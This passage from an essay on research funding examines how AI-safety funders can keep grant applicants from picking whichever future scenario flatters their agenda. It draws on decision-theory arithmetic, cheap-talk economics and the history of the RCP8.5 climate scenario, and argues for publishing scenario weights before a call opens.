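or 2.7%. If the proposal mentions only the late arrival, it looks like a 30% bet, about eleven times better than it is. In the earlier four-agenda table, theory had a break-even weight of 7/13, and a scenario with a 2.7% chance would need about 42 times the leverage of the alternatives to reach that.

The assumptions may make one another more likely. If a late arrival made the theory's success 60% likely, and success made adoption 60% likely, the chance of all three would be 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 10.8%. A reviewer should therefore ask how likely each assumption is if the previous ones are true, and multiply those figures.

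The multiplication works just as well for someone who is optimistic about alignment, but Yudkowsky's other replies depend more on his own picture of AI. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be through a surprise that nobody chose in advance, and that the people who kept working on the world as they saw it will be the ones who benefit. He also thinks desperate schemes usually do harm, partly by drawing effort away from the most likely scenario. He gave no data for either claim.

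He did suggest a way for pessimists to compare projects without pretending that things are better than they are: measure progress in the logarithm of the odds of survival. Every doubling of the odds then counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts as much as raising it from 10% to about 18%. This may help a discouraged researcher choose what to do next, but it would be a poor scale for a funder comparing scenarios, because the second improvement adds about 80 times as much to the chance of survival.

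In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish (2022) agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but found his way of putting it demoralising. Ladish took an alternative framing from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which cards could still win the game ("outs") and plays assuming one of them will turn up.

That sounds like permission to pick a convenient scenario, and Ladish accepted that people might take it that way. In response, he separated comfortable improbabilities from things that must go right for humanity to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several such things. He thinks it is legitimate to pick one and work on it, even if the rest of the plan is unlikely to come together in time.

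This suggests a funder could ask whether a project tries to bring about something unlikely or assumes it. One interpretability group might say that nearly every workable plan needs a way to detect hidden aims in a model, and that it has a 10% chance of building one. Another group might have a method that works only if models never learn to hide their aims from it, which the group thinks is 10% likely. Both projects will probably fail, but a working detector would be useful in most scenarios, while the other method would be useful only in the scenario its group assumed.

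Several commenters on Ladish's post thought the comparison to a card game was dangerous. A Magic player can know every card in the deck, but Joe Collman warned that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, and that people who play to the ones they can think of may ruin other outs without noticing. Another commenter pointed out that a costly action might be worth taking for a 2% better chance of survival but not for a 0.02% better chance, and that the slogan discourages people from asking which they have. A third expected that a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership would work at cross-purposes. In reply to some of these worries, Ladish said that he didn't currently know of any outs and was working on things they might require.

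### An exercise with a puzzle game

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"*, Raemon (2024) describes watching people do something close to what Yudkowsky had complained about. They were playing Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players push objects, including the words that make up the rules, around a grid. Players normally learn by trying things out, but Raemon asked these people to write a complete plan before making a move, give each step a probability, and aim to solve the level on the first attempt.

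Three fairly junior alignment researchers did this in separate sessions. Two were new to the game and had finished a couple of easy levels before reaching a hard one, while the third had played before. Each studied the level, decided it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, and gave that assumption about a 70% chance. All three were wrong. Each then tried two more assumptions in turn, gave them about the same probability, and was wrong both times. The only sign of learning Raemon reports is that one of them dropped to 60% on a later attempt.

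All nine predictions were wrong. If the stated probabilities had been accurate and the attempts independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 38,000. The attempts weren't independent, since each person was stuck on one level and probably carried the same misunderstanding from one plan to the next, but it is still hard to believe that 70% was reasonable.

Raemon's girlfriend ran a similar exercise with other young people, who were also overconfident. A later group included more experienced people from AI safety, several of them pessimists, and did better. One solved the level on the first attempt. Another failed but had appropriately estimated a low chance of success. A third gave roughly even odds on each of three attempts and was shaken by how unexpected the mistakes were.

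This is an anecdote about a handful of people. Raemon had no comparison group and didn't know whether the first three had ever practised estimating probabilities. Baba Is You is also designed to be counterintuitive. And the players' reasoning was better than it sounds. Every level has a solution, so if a level can be solved only when an assumption is true, the assumption must be true. Their mistake was to think they had ruled out everything else. Alignment researchers who reason this way can make the same mistake, and they also have no guarantee that a solution exists.

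The players had no grant at stake, but they rated an assumption 70% likely once their plan needed it, even though they had just called it doubtful. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that many convenient scenarios in grant applications could be honest mistakes. It also suggests that funders shouldn't be too reassured when an applicant states a probability, because the number may reflect how badly the plan needs the assumption.

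### Judging an argument apart from its motive

In the April 2025 exchange over agent foundations, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie asked whether Vladimir_Nesov's argument that AI systems could finish today's theory came from motivated reasoning. The question was fair, but the answer wouldn't settle the dispute, because a theorist who badly wants a justification may still find a good one.

Anyone who builds monitors for existing models also has a motive, since they would benefit if funders accepted Segerie's estimate that short timelines make theory about ten times less useful. A reviewer can't see any of these motives but can check the claims the argument relies on.

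One assumption is that AI systems will be able to do serious research before they become too dangerous to trust with it. Some commenters thought this was wishful. Another is that someone will direct those systems to work on agent foundations. Nikola Jurkovic expected that AI companies' leaders, or AI systems they deferred to, would make that decision. A theory the leaders didn't respect would then probably not be pursued, so he thought theorists should concentrate on earning credibility. John Wentworth disagreed, arguing that as long as one leading company sells access to its models, outside researchers can use them for whatever they like. Lucas Teixeira answered that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research, and Thane Ruthenis answered that they might stop offering their best models to the public.

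The argument also works only if today's unfinished theory helps the AI systems that inherit it. Segerie doubted this too, because a fundamentally wrong theory could entrench bad ideas.

Even if all these claims are true, they aren't a reason to favor agent foundations over other slow agendas. Vladimir_Nesov's reasoning applies to any research that people could hand to an AI half-finished, and one commenter used it to defend research on ageing. Reviewers can test an applicant's argument by substituting a rival agenda. If the argument works equally well, it may be sound, but it gives the funder no reason to prefer this applicant.

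Segerie and Vladimir_Nesov still disagree about how much less theory is worth on a short timeline. Segerie didn't explain where the factor of ten came from, and Vladimir_Nesov gave no number. In the invented four-agenda table, theory scores 9 on the long timeline and 1 on the short one, which is close to Segerie's estimate. With equal weights, theory's score on the short timeline would have to rise from 1 to 6 to tie with evaluations. Vladimir_Nesov makes a good case that the score shouldn't be zero, but doesn't show that it should be as high as 6.

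### Signs that justify a follow-up question

Reviewers can look for four signs in an application. Scenario shoppers have a reason to produce each of them, but so do many sincere applicants.

The easiest sign to spot is a scenario with no probability attached. In the invented call described earlier, the theorist left out her one-in-ten estimate because it would have hurt her case. But most applicants leave out probabilities because nobody asked for them. Raemon suspects that few researchers turn their plans into something they could bet on, since that takes effort. An applicant may also fear that an honest 15% will look weak beside a rival proposal that gives no figure.

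A change of scenario between applications is stronger evidence of shopping, though the funder can only check for one if it has kept the old applications. If a group proposed theoretical work last year because AI would arrive late, and proposes the same work this year because AI will arrive soon and complete it, the reviewer should ask what changed. The group may have revised its forecast in response to new evidence, as it should. The funder may have changed its list of scenarios, or the group may be asking for something different. By Forethought's reasoning, one organisation could sensibly cite 2027 when it wants salaries for experienced staff and 2035 when it wants a large fund to spend over a decade. The change is most suspicious when the work stays the same, the new scenario is one in which the funder ranks that work higher, and the application doesn't mention the earlier scenario.

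Stacked assumptions need more care because, as Ladish says, every ambitious project depends on several things going right. An applicant who lists six assumptions may have thought harder than one who lists a single assumption. Raemon is more hopeful about researchers who write down their basic assumptions and ask what they would do if those were wrong. If a funder marked applicants down for long lists, they would soon start submitting short ones. An application is worrying when its later pages depend on assumptions that its claim about the scenario leaves out, so that it presents a 2.7% chance as 30%.

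The last sign is that the application doesn't mention any other scenario. A shopper doesn't want to mention that theory scores 1 on the short timeline. A specialist may leave out the other scenarios because the form asked for one and allowed 500 words, or because they assume the funder will cover the others with other grants. That assumption would fit Delaney's advice to specialise, with staff at leading AI developers concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones.

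Even a fairly good sign leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose again that 20% of applicants are shopping. If 30% of shoppers change scenario between applications, compared with 5% of sincere applicants, then the share of changers who are shopping is

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.6

These figures are invented, and they assume that shoppers are six times as likely as sincere applicants to change scenario. Even so, a funder that rejected everyone who changed scenario would be wrong about two in five of them, so it would do better to ask them why they changed.

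Two signs of scenario shopping together are not always much stronger evidence than one. If the application form is short and doesn't ask how likely the scenario is, applicants will leave out both a probability and any account of other scenarios, whatever their motives. If nearly every proposal in a round shows both signs, the funder should check its form before suspecting the applicants.

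## How free choice of scenario weakens a priority exercise

If applicants may choose the scenario, a funder's ranking gives staff little help in choosing between proposals, even when every applicant is honest. Staff usually can't tell scenario shoppers from sincere specialists. The conclusion that the ranking helps little rests on reasoning about incentives and on a standard economic model, since nobody appears to have followed an alignment funder's ranking through a funding round. Climate research offers a partial test, because thousands of climate studies have used a short list of emissions pathways that had no probabilities attached.

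### How the funder loses its grounds for refusing

Funders rank agendas largely so that they can turn people down. Good proposals together usually cost more than the funder has, and a ranking gives staff grounds for refusing that they can apply to every applicant.

Suppose the fictional funder whose reviewers scored four agendas on three timelines receives ten proposals for each agenda and can pay for ten in all. If the timelines count equally, evaluations rank first, and staff can tell the other thirty applicants that their agendas ranked lower. If each applicant may choose a timeline instead, the thirty applicants in monitoring, interpretability and theory can each choose one on which their agenda ranks first. The ranking then counts against only the ten evaluations proposals.

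Staff still have to refuse at least twenty of those thirty, and each rejected applicant can point out that the funder ranked their agenda first. The funder could answer that it considers the applicant's timeline unlikely, or that extra work would achieve little on that timeline. Either answer might be good, but both are judgments about scenario weights, which the funder never published and may never have set. Staff will probably fall back on track records or their own sense of which work is exciting. Those criteria may be sensible, but the funder could have used them without a ranking.

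The scenario an applicant names does not help the reviewer choose, because applicants who shop for a scenario and sincere specialists both mostly cite the one that favours their agenda.

Advocates can also try to change the list of scenarios. Evaluations don't rank first on any of the existing timelines, so their advocates might ask the funder to add one between the short and medium timelines, which sounds reasonable. If each agenda's score on the new timeline were 40% of its short-timeline score plus 60% of its medium-timeline score, evaluations would get 7.0, monitoring 6.6, interpretability 6.4 and theory 2.8. Every agenda would then rank first on at least one timeline, so the ranking would no longer count against any of them.

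The funder could still reject the weakest agendas, because an in-between timeline can't help an agenda that loses to the same rival on all the other timelines. But most of the hard decisions are between agendas that each do well in some future.

### When a costless claim is informative

Economists use "cheap talk" for claims that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) reject two assumptions that economists sometimes make about such claims: that they generally work well, and that nobody should ever believe them.

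In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The receiver knows how the sender's interests differ from its own and allows for this when reading the message.

An ordinary grant application is close to the case in which an applicant's choice of scenario is least informative. As Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Lecture 4*, cheap-talk games always have a "babbling equilibrium", in which the messages carry no information. Some games have no other equilibrium, for example when the sender always wants the receiver to say yes. An applicant nearly always wants the funder to say yes. If naming a certain scenario raised a theorist's chance of a grant, every theorist would name it, and a sensible reviewer would stop giving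 them credit for it.

Crawford and Sobel's main result covers the cases in between, where the two sides partly agree. Suppose a funder hasn't yet set its weights and asks a theorist how much weight the long timeline deserves, from 0 to 1. Before she answers, the funder considers every value equally likely. The funder wants to use the right weight, but the theorist wants it to use that weight plus b, where b is her bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the weight chosen and the one it wants.

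The theorist can't convey an exact figure. If the funder believed her to the second decimal place, she would add b to the truth. But she can credibly say which of several ranges the right weight falls in. For this to work, a theorist whose honest answer lies exactly on the boundary between two ranges must have no reason to prefer one over the other. The funder responds to a range by choosing its midpoint, so the weight she wants must lie halfway between the two midpoints. For a boundary aᵢ, with aᵢ₋₁ and aᵢ₊₁ the boundaries on either side, this means

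aᵢ + b = ½ [(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2]

which rearranges to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. The ranges have to fit between 0 and 1, so a larger bias leaves room for fewer of them. The last column of the table gives the funder's typical error (the root mean square) when it uses as many ranges as possible.

| Theorist's bias (b) | Most ranges possible | Boundaries between them | Funder's typical error |
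|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None | 0.29 |

With a bias of 0.02, the funder learns a good deal, though more from modest claims than from bold ones. A theorist can credibly say that the long timeline deserves less than 0.04, because saying so hurts her, but from her strongest claim the funder can infer only that it deserves between 0.64 and 1. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the funder learns nothing by asking.

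Many applicants probably have a larger bias than that. In the four-agenda table, theory comes first only if the long timeline gets a weight of about 0.54. A theorist who privately thinks the timeline deserves 0.10 would need the funder to overstate it by 0.44. But alignment researchers often share the funder's main aim of avoiding a catastrophe, and some would prefer the money to go to a better project. Nobody has measured how large the bias is in practice. The model also assumes that the sender knows the right answer, but no theorist knows when AI will arrive, so she can report only her own judgment.

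Asking applicants to name a scenario can help a funder choose reviewers even when the answers are useless for ranking proposals. If the funder uses the answer only to choose a reviewer, a theorist has every reason to answer truthfully, because she gains nothing from a reviewer who expects her to be building monitors.

Economists have separate models for claims the listener can check. In these models, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains, people can withhold information but can't lie. A grant application contains both checkable and uncheckable claims. The funder can check that theory ranks first on the long timeline, but not how likely the applicant thinks that timeline is.

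In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver may be left uninformed but is never fooled. But a real reviewer who takes the claim "first under the funder's own ranking" at face value does worse than one who ignores it. In climate research, many readers took a scenario's label at face value.

### How a climate worst case became "business as usual"

Climate modellers have to supply their models with future greenhouse gas levels, which depend on population, wealth, technology and policy. For years, energy modellers wrote a story about society first and worked out the emissions from it. In the late 2000s that would have taken too long. According to RealClimate (2026), a blog written by climate scientists, the energy modellers instead picked a few pathways that covered 99% of the published scenarios, so that climate modellers could start work, and planned to add plausible stories about society later.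 RealClimate explains that the reasons behind a pathway are secondary for a climate modeller, provided there is a low, a middle and a high one.

The result was four Representative Concentration Pathways, or RCPs: RCP2.6, RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. Each is named for the extra heat trapped by 2100, in watts per square metre. The developers attached no likelihood to any of them, a practice climate scientists had already argued over.

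Hausfather (2019) traces the history of RCP8.5 in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, written for Carbon Brief, a climate news site. The scenario's forcing (the trapped heat that the 8.5 refers to) was higher than in about 90% of published scenarios without climate policy. Modellers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are, so this doesn't mean RCP8.5 had a 10% probability. Its developers reached such high forcing by assuming a large population, slow technological progress and heavy coal use.

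The "business as usual" label came from an ambiguous phrase. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed the pathway, described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that its emissions were at the high end of the range for futures without climate policy. Many readers thought they meant the future the world was heading for, and Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the paper introducing the four pathways, also told Hausfather that RCP8.5 was never meant to be business as usual.

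RCP8.5 was also the only one of the four pathways that its developers had produced without any climate policy, although they said RCP6.0 could represent a medium scenario without one. Researchers who wanted to show what policy could achieve therefore compared RCP8.5 with one of the lower pathways. *Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a study of South Korea, treats RCP8.5 as business as usual and RCP4.5 as the manageable alternative. The pathways' designers had warned against such comparisons. Each pathway came from a different model with its own assumptions about population, economics and technology, so the gap between two of them doesn't measure the effect of policy.

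People still disagree about how far the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, was responsible for the "business as usual" label on RCP8.5. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, say that the IPCC presented RCP8.5 as its one business-as-usual scenario. Scientists at NASA replied that recent IPCC reports don't use the term. Pielke (2024), in *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*, says that the 2021 report used it many times. By 2022, according to a passage quoted in Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5*, the IPCC's position was that such high-end scenarios are very useful for exploring risks but that nobody should present them as business as usual.

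### How often researchers used it, and why

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, and Justin Ritchie, who studies energy scenarios, searched Google Scholar for papers that used the highest pathways. They found more than 8,500 published between the start of 2020 and mid-June 2021. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5, and nearly 1,500 used SSP5-8.5, its successor in the next generation of scenarios. In a later search, Pielke found that the cumulative total for RCP8.5 had grown from almost 17,000 in 2020 to more than 45,000 by 2024.

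These figures are rough. *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (Pielke, 2026) gives a rate of about 20 RCP8.5 studies a day in early 2020, but the joint count averages 13 or 14 a day over the next year and a half. We also don't have a total for all relevant climate research, so 45,000 papers might be most of it or a modest part.

Pielke also reports that RCP8.5 accounted for more than half of all mentions of the four pathways in the 2018 US National Climate Assessment, and for nearly 60% in the IPCC's special report on the oceans and ice. In the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report its share was about a third, only slightly above the quarter that an equal split would give.

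Searching for a pathway's name can't show how a paper used it. In *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, which prints replies to Pielke and Ritchie in Issues in Science and Technology, the NASA scientists argue that a paper's results may not depend on whether its scenario is realistic, and they call counting mentions "pointless and misleading". That is too strong, because the counts show that one pathway was very widely used. However, they don't show how many of the papers were wrong to use it.

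Pielke and Ritchie give several causes for the misuse of climate scenarios, and they don't think it required bad faith. In the abstract of *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment* (2020), they point to the competing needs of different users, who treated pathways meant for exploration as guides to policy. They also blame the complexity of the scenarios, careless habits that nobody corrected, and a temporary shortcut with lasting effects. They argue that the IPCC had gone beyond assessing the literature and begun to coordinate it. The preference for a high pathway was partly practical, because modellers wanted to compare their results with older work that had also used very high emissions.

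Pielke also describes an incentive that looks more like scenario shopping. RCP8.5 produced the most striking results, which appealed to journal editors, reporters and university press offices. He thinks this suited researchers whose careers depend on being published and noticed. His account is plausible, but he offers no evidence about why any particular researcher chose RCP8.5.

After the IPCC published an earlier set of scenarios without likelihoods, some environmental groups objected that it made a modest fall in emissions look possible without climate policy, according to a review by van Vuuren and colleagues that Pielke and Ritchie cite. The groups weren't applying for grants, but they understood that including a scenario in an official list could weaken their case.

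### The case for using RCP8.5

Temperature and rainfall vary naturally from year to year, and in a model with modest warming this variation can hide the change a researcher is looking for. Modellers have therefore long used unrealistically strong inputs, such as an instant quadrupling of carbon dioxide, to make the effects easier to see. One of the scientists who replied to Pielke and Ritchie was using RCP8.5 to study what happens as the planet passes certain temperatures. For that purpose, it matters little whether a world that passes 1.5°C goes on to reach 3°C or something hotter.

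RCP8.5 also helps people study severe risks. In E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won't happen, scientists say*, Bob Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, points out that researchers want to know how models behave in a world 5°C warmer. Lower emissions than RCP8.5's could also cause severe warming if the planet responds more strongly than expected. When scientists fed RCP8.5's emissions into models that calculate how much carbon stays in the air, carbon dioxide levels came out 44 parts per million higher on average than the pathway specifies.

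How much attention a worst case deserves depends partly on its likelihood, and estimates varied widely. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among futures without climate policy, and a study co-written by the economist William Nordhaus that found a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* puts the chance of exceeding SSP5-8.5's emissions in 2100 well below 1%. These figures measure slightly different things, but a researcher could find one to cite whether they wanted to defend the pathway or attack it.

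Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) argued in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* that RCP8.5 was realistic for the near future. They found that the scenario's total CO2 emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the recorded total, and judged it the best match for emissions up to mid-century under the policies of the time. They thought the doubtful later part of the pathway mattered less, since most decisions about climate risk concern only the next few decades.

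Critics answered that the match came from two offsetting errors in the pathway, too much carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and too little from land use. Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) maintained in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* that RCP8.5 fits total emissions to 2050 better than the other three pathways do. Even if they were right, their argument would support using RCP8.5 until about 2050, but not presenting its climate in 2100 as the expected result of doing nothing.

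Chris Field, who directs an environmental institute at Stanford, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the pathway as a point of comparison. They accepted that "business as usual" was imprecise but denied that using the phrase was a failure of scientific integrity. They also believed that warnings about a high-emissions future had helped bring about the policies and technology that made that future unlikely.

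### The retirement of the high pathway in 2026

In April 2026 the scientists designing scenarios for the next round of climate modelling dropped the old high pathway. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) wrote that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible", citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy, and recent trends in emissions. They also called plausibility a subjective judgment and again assigned no probabilities to the scenarios.

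The new high scenario is meant to be as high as is still plausible. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares it with SSP5-8.5 using the same simple climate model. Annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in the new scenario, compared with about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, and warming by then is 3.3°C rather than 4.7°C.

The designers also renamed the scenarios "high", "medium", "low" and so on, and dropped the one that imagined a world without climate policy. The medium scenario continues the policies of 2025, but they warn readers not to treat it as the most likely. Before settling the list, they sent a draft to about 80 interested people and later held an open review. A funder could consult applicants in a similar way, though the applicants' grants might depend on the answer.

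In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) respond to people, including the US president, who saw the change as an admission that climate science had been wrong. They argue that RCP8.5 was never the likely outcome, even without climate policy, and that the world has still made real progress. They blame the confusion partly on a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who make the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them.

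Hausfather and colleagues also estimate how much the choice of baseline matters. The new medium scenario leads to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, which is 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. But the published scenarios without new climate policy averaged about 3.5°C. Measured against that average, policy and technology have cut expected warming by about 0.7°C. Using RCP8.5 as the baseline makes the progress look about 2.4 times as large. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened without those changes, so the 0.7°C is also an estimate.

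Pielke rejects the idea that climate policy made the extreme scenarios implausible, and thinks they were poor descriptions of the world all along. But that judgement is easier to make in hindsight. Skeptical Science, a website that explains climate research, points out that around 2010 many people expected about 4°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. Pielke himself co-wrote a 2008 paper criticising baseline scenarios for assuming too much progress towards clean energy without any policy to bring it about.

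The correction was slow. In 2017, Ritchie and a colleague questioned RCP8.5's coal use, and in 2020 Hausfather and Peters asked scientists to stop presenting the pathway as the most likely outcome. Pielke still counts about 30 new papers a day in 2026 that use RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5. Some will be legitimate experiments, and others probably began years ago. A funding round usually lasts a few months, so a funder that listed a misleading scenario could easily spend the money before anyone persuaded it to change the list.

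### How far the comparison holds

The climate case can't show whether grant applicants would choose the scenario that ranks their own work highest, because climate researchers weren't choosing from a ranking of their own agendas. A hydrologist who used RCP8.5 to study floods was not claiming that floods deserved more money than forests, and no funder had promised to favour whichever field ranked highest under that pathway.

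Alignment applicants who shopped for scenarios would probably also scatter, with theorists citing late AI and monitoring groups citing early AI, whereas climate researchers gathered around one pathway. The climate researchers' choice was not entirely free. Climate models take a lot of computing time, so modelling groups can simulate only a few scenarios, and the organisers of the previous round gave SSP5-8.5 the highest priority. Many researchers who studied the effects of warming may have used the pathway that came with the best data.

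The comparison is closer in its effect on readers. The developers published a list of scenarios without probabilities, a convenient scenario acquired a misleading name, and people outside the small group that built the list mistook an extreme case for a forecast. Even so, nobody can say how much the missing probabilities contributed to that mistake, because there was no similar list with probabilities for comparison.

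The pathway's popularity also doesn't show why researchers chose it. Pielke and Ritchie's count would include a paper whether the researcher wanted a striking headline or needed a strong signal.

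## Setting scenario weights before applications open

The climate pathways came without published likelihoods, so readers supplied their own. A funder can avoid this by deciding how much each scenario counts before anyone applies, then using the same weights for every proposal. A theorist can still write about AI arriving late, but the funder will give that scenario the same weight in her proposal as in her rivals'.

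No alignment funder seems to have published scenario weights before opening a call, so nobody knows how applicants would respond. The evidence comes from a calculation by a funder's employee, a research note on leverage, recent forecasts of AI progress, and older experience in particle physics and climate research.

### The procedure

The funder starts by fixing the scenarios. Each timeline needs a stated capability and a range of dates for its arrival. The ranges must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility, including that the capability never arrives. Threat models are harder to add because they can overlap with timelines. For example, "AI arrives by 2029" and "the main danger is deceptive models" can both be true. A funder who wants to use both has to pair each timeline with each threat model and weight the pairs.

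Next, the funder estimates the probability of each scenario and, separately, its leverage. Delaney observes that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can influence more. Ideally, different people make the two estimates, and all of them finish before they see how the agendas score. Otherwise, someone who knows that theory scores 9 on the long timeline can choose estimates that produce the ranking they want.

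The funder then multiplies the two figures for each scenario and divides by the total, so that the weights add up to 1:

wᵢ = pᵢLᵢ / (p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of scenario i and Lᵢ is its leverage. Doubling every Lᵢ leaves the weights unchanged, so the funder only needs to know how many times more good a grant does in one scenario than in another.

The funder should count leverage only once. If a 9 represents the same amount of good on the short timeline as on the long one, the reviewers' scores already include leverage, and the funder should weight them by probability alone. If reviewers compare each agenda only with others on the same timeline, the funder also needs to weight by leverage to make points on different timelines comparable. The calculations below treat the invented scores for the four agendas as the second kind.

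Finally, the funder publishes the weights and the reasons for them when the call opens, with a date for the next revision. Evidence that arrives during a round counts towards the next round. Without that rule, applicants would have a reason to keep arguing about timelines until the last grant decision.

### How leverage changes the result

The fullest worked example is in *Timelines to what*, published on Coefficient Giving's Substack in 2026 by an associate program officer there who works on AI governance and policy and uses the name tlevin. To help people plan their work, tlevin proposes a "DIAL distribution", short for decision importance adjusted for leverage. Coefficient Giving has not adopted it as a rule for grants.

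People make some important decisions before powerful AI arrives and others afterwards. For leverage, tlevin counts the period before 2029 as three times as valuable to work on as the years from 2029 to 2036, and the period after 2036 as a third as valuable as those years. These figures come from a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Share of total |
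|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45.0 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25.0 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20.0 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The higher figure for short timelines rests on Greenblatt's arguments, which largely match Delaney's, that early arrivals are more neglected and easier to plan for. The numbers have a weaker basis. They are adapted from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving staff, and tlevin says they may be totally wrong.

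The post applies them to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. Without leverage, the degree is slightly better. The student misses the first period but gets 1.4 × 45 = 63 points of importance from the next two, compared with 15 + 45 = 60 for starting work now. With leverage, the degree is much worse, at about 61 points to 87.

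The same happens to research agendas. Merging the two middle periods leaves three, which can serve as the short, medium and long timelines when applying the figures to the four-agenda example.

| Agenda | Importance only (15/45/40) | With leverage (44/44/13) |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 4.40 | 6.35 |
| Interpretability | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Theory | 5.55 | 3.34 |
| Evaluations | 6.20 | 6.74 |

Interpretability ranks first and monitoring last when leverage is left out, but including it puts evaluations first and monitoring a close second. A funder who fixed only the figures used in the first ranking would leave applicants free to argue about leverage, which is easier to argue about because no later event will prove anyone wrong.

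An applicant could change which research area ranks first by choosing leverage figures that would not look absurd in a proposal. With decision importance held at 15%, 45% and 40%, and the long timeline's leverage at a third, interpretability ranks first if the short timeline has less than about 1.3 times the leverage of the medium one. Evaluations rank first between 1.3 and 4.3 times, and monitoring ranks first above that. A theorist would have to argue for more leverage in the long timeline. If the short and medium timelines have equal leverage, theory ranks first once the long timeline has about 1.9 times as much.

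The ranking also depends on whether a funder weights scenarios by importance or by probability. According to tlevin, Greenblatt forecasts a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028. If a funder puts 25% on the short timeline instead of 15%, divides the rest in the same proportions and keeps tlevin's leverage estimates, monitoring overtakes evaluations by 7.09 to 6.81. Decision importance already reflects a judgment about when people can influence events, so a funder who uses it should check that the leverage estimates don't count the same consideration again.

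### A different estimate of leverage

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor treat leverage as depending on the kind of work. They consider both work to prevent AI takeover and work to improve the future if no takeover happens, such as preventing coups carried out with AI. The value of the second kind is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover.

They conclude that work against takeover probably has the most leverage if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away, and they suggest that funders plan around 2035. Work to improve the future has more leverage on timelines of ten years or longer, partly because humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover. They tentatively recommend planning around 2045 for that work.

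Some of the disagreement with tlevin arises because money is hard to spend well on a short timeline. MacAskill and Taylor expect that on a longer timeline, funders would have time to build organisations and might be able to pay for AI systems to do research on a large scale. Tlevin was advising an individual on a career, so a threefold bonus for short timelines could be right for that person but wrong for a foundation.

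The two authors also estimated how good a future without takeover would be on each timeline. Each separately estimated and multiplied four probabilities: that nobody seizes extreme power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have influence, and that they then reason well and cooperate.

| Author | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
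| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Taylor's figure for 2027 is almost five times MacAskill's, mainly because she puts the chance of good enough values at 57% and he puts it at 16%. But both think the 2035 future would be better than the 2027 one, by 29% and 54%. A funder needs only these ratios, so people who disagree widely about the future can still give fairly similar leverage figures.

Publishing the workings lets readers check them. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 are 75%, 95%, 55% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. With the corrected figure, the 2035 future is about 75% better than the 2045 one, instead of 93%. The 2035 future still ranks first, but a funder using her figures would give the long timeline slightly more weight after the correction.

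These estimates cover only part of leverage, since they leave out how much a grant could reduce the risk on each timeline. If that reduction were the same on all three, Taylor's published figures would give leverages of 0.78, 1 and 0.52. With the 15/45/40 split, interpretability would then rank first at 6.86, ahead of evaluations at 6.46, with theory and monitoring both below 5. An interpretability group could cite Forethought while an evaluations group cited tlevin, and both sources would be serious attempts to estimate the same quantity.

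MacAskill and Taylor would probably discourage either group from relying on the numbers. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short timeline come out best. They care more about the general point that the calculation should include the value of what survives.

Their split also lets applicants choose a leverage figure by changing how they describe their work. A theorist who says her work prevents takeover gets the leverage for 2035 or earlier, but if she says it improves the future after takeover is avoided, she can claim the leverage for 2045. The funder has to decide which kind of benefit the call is for, and set its leverage figures for that benefit and the size of grant it plans to make.

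### How far forecasts differ and how quickly they change

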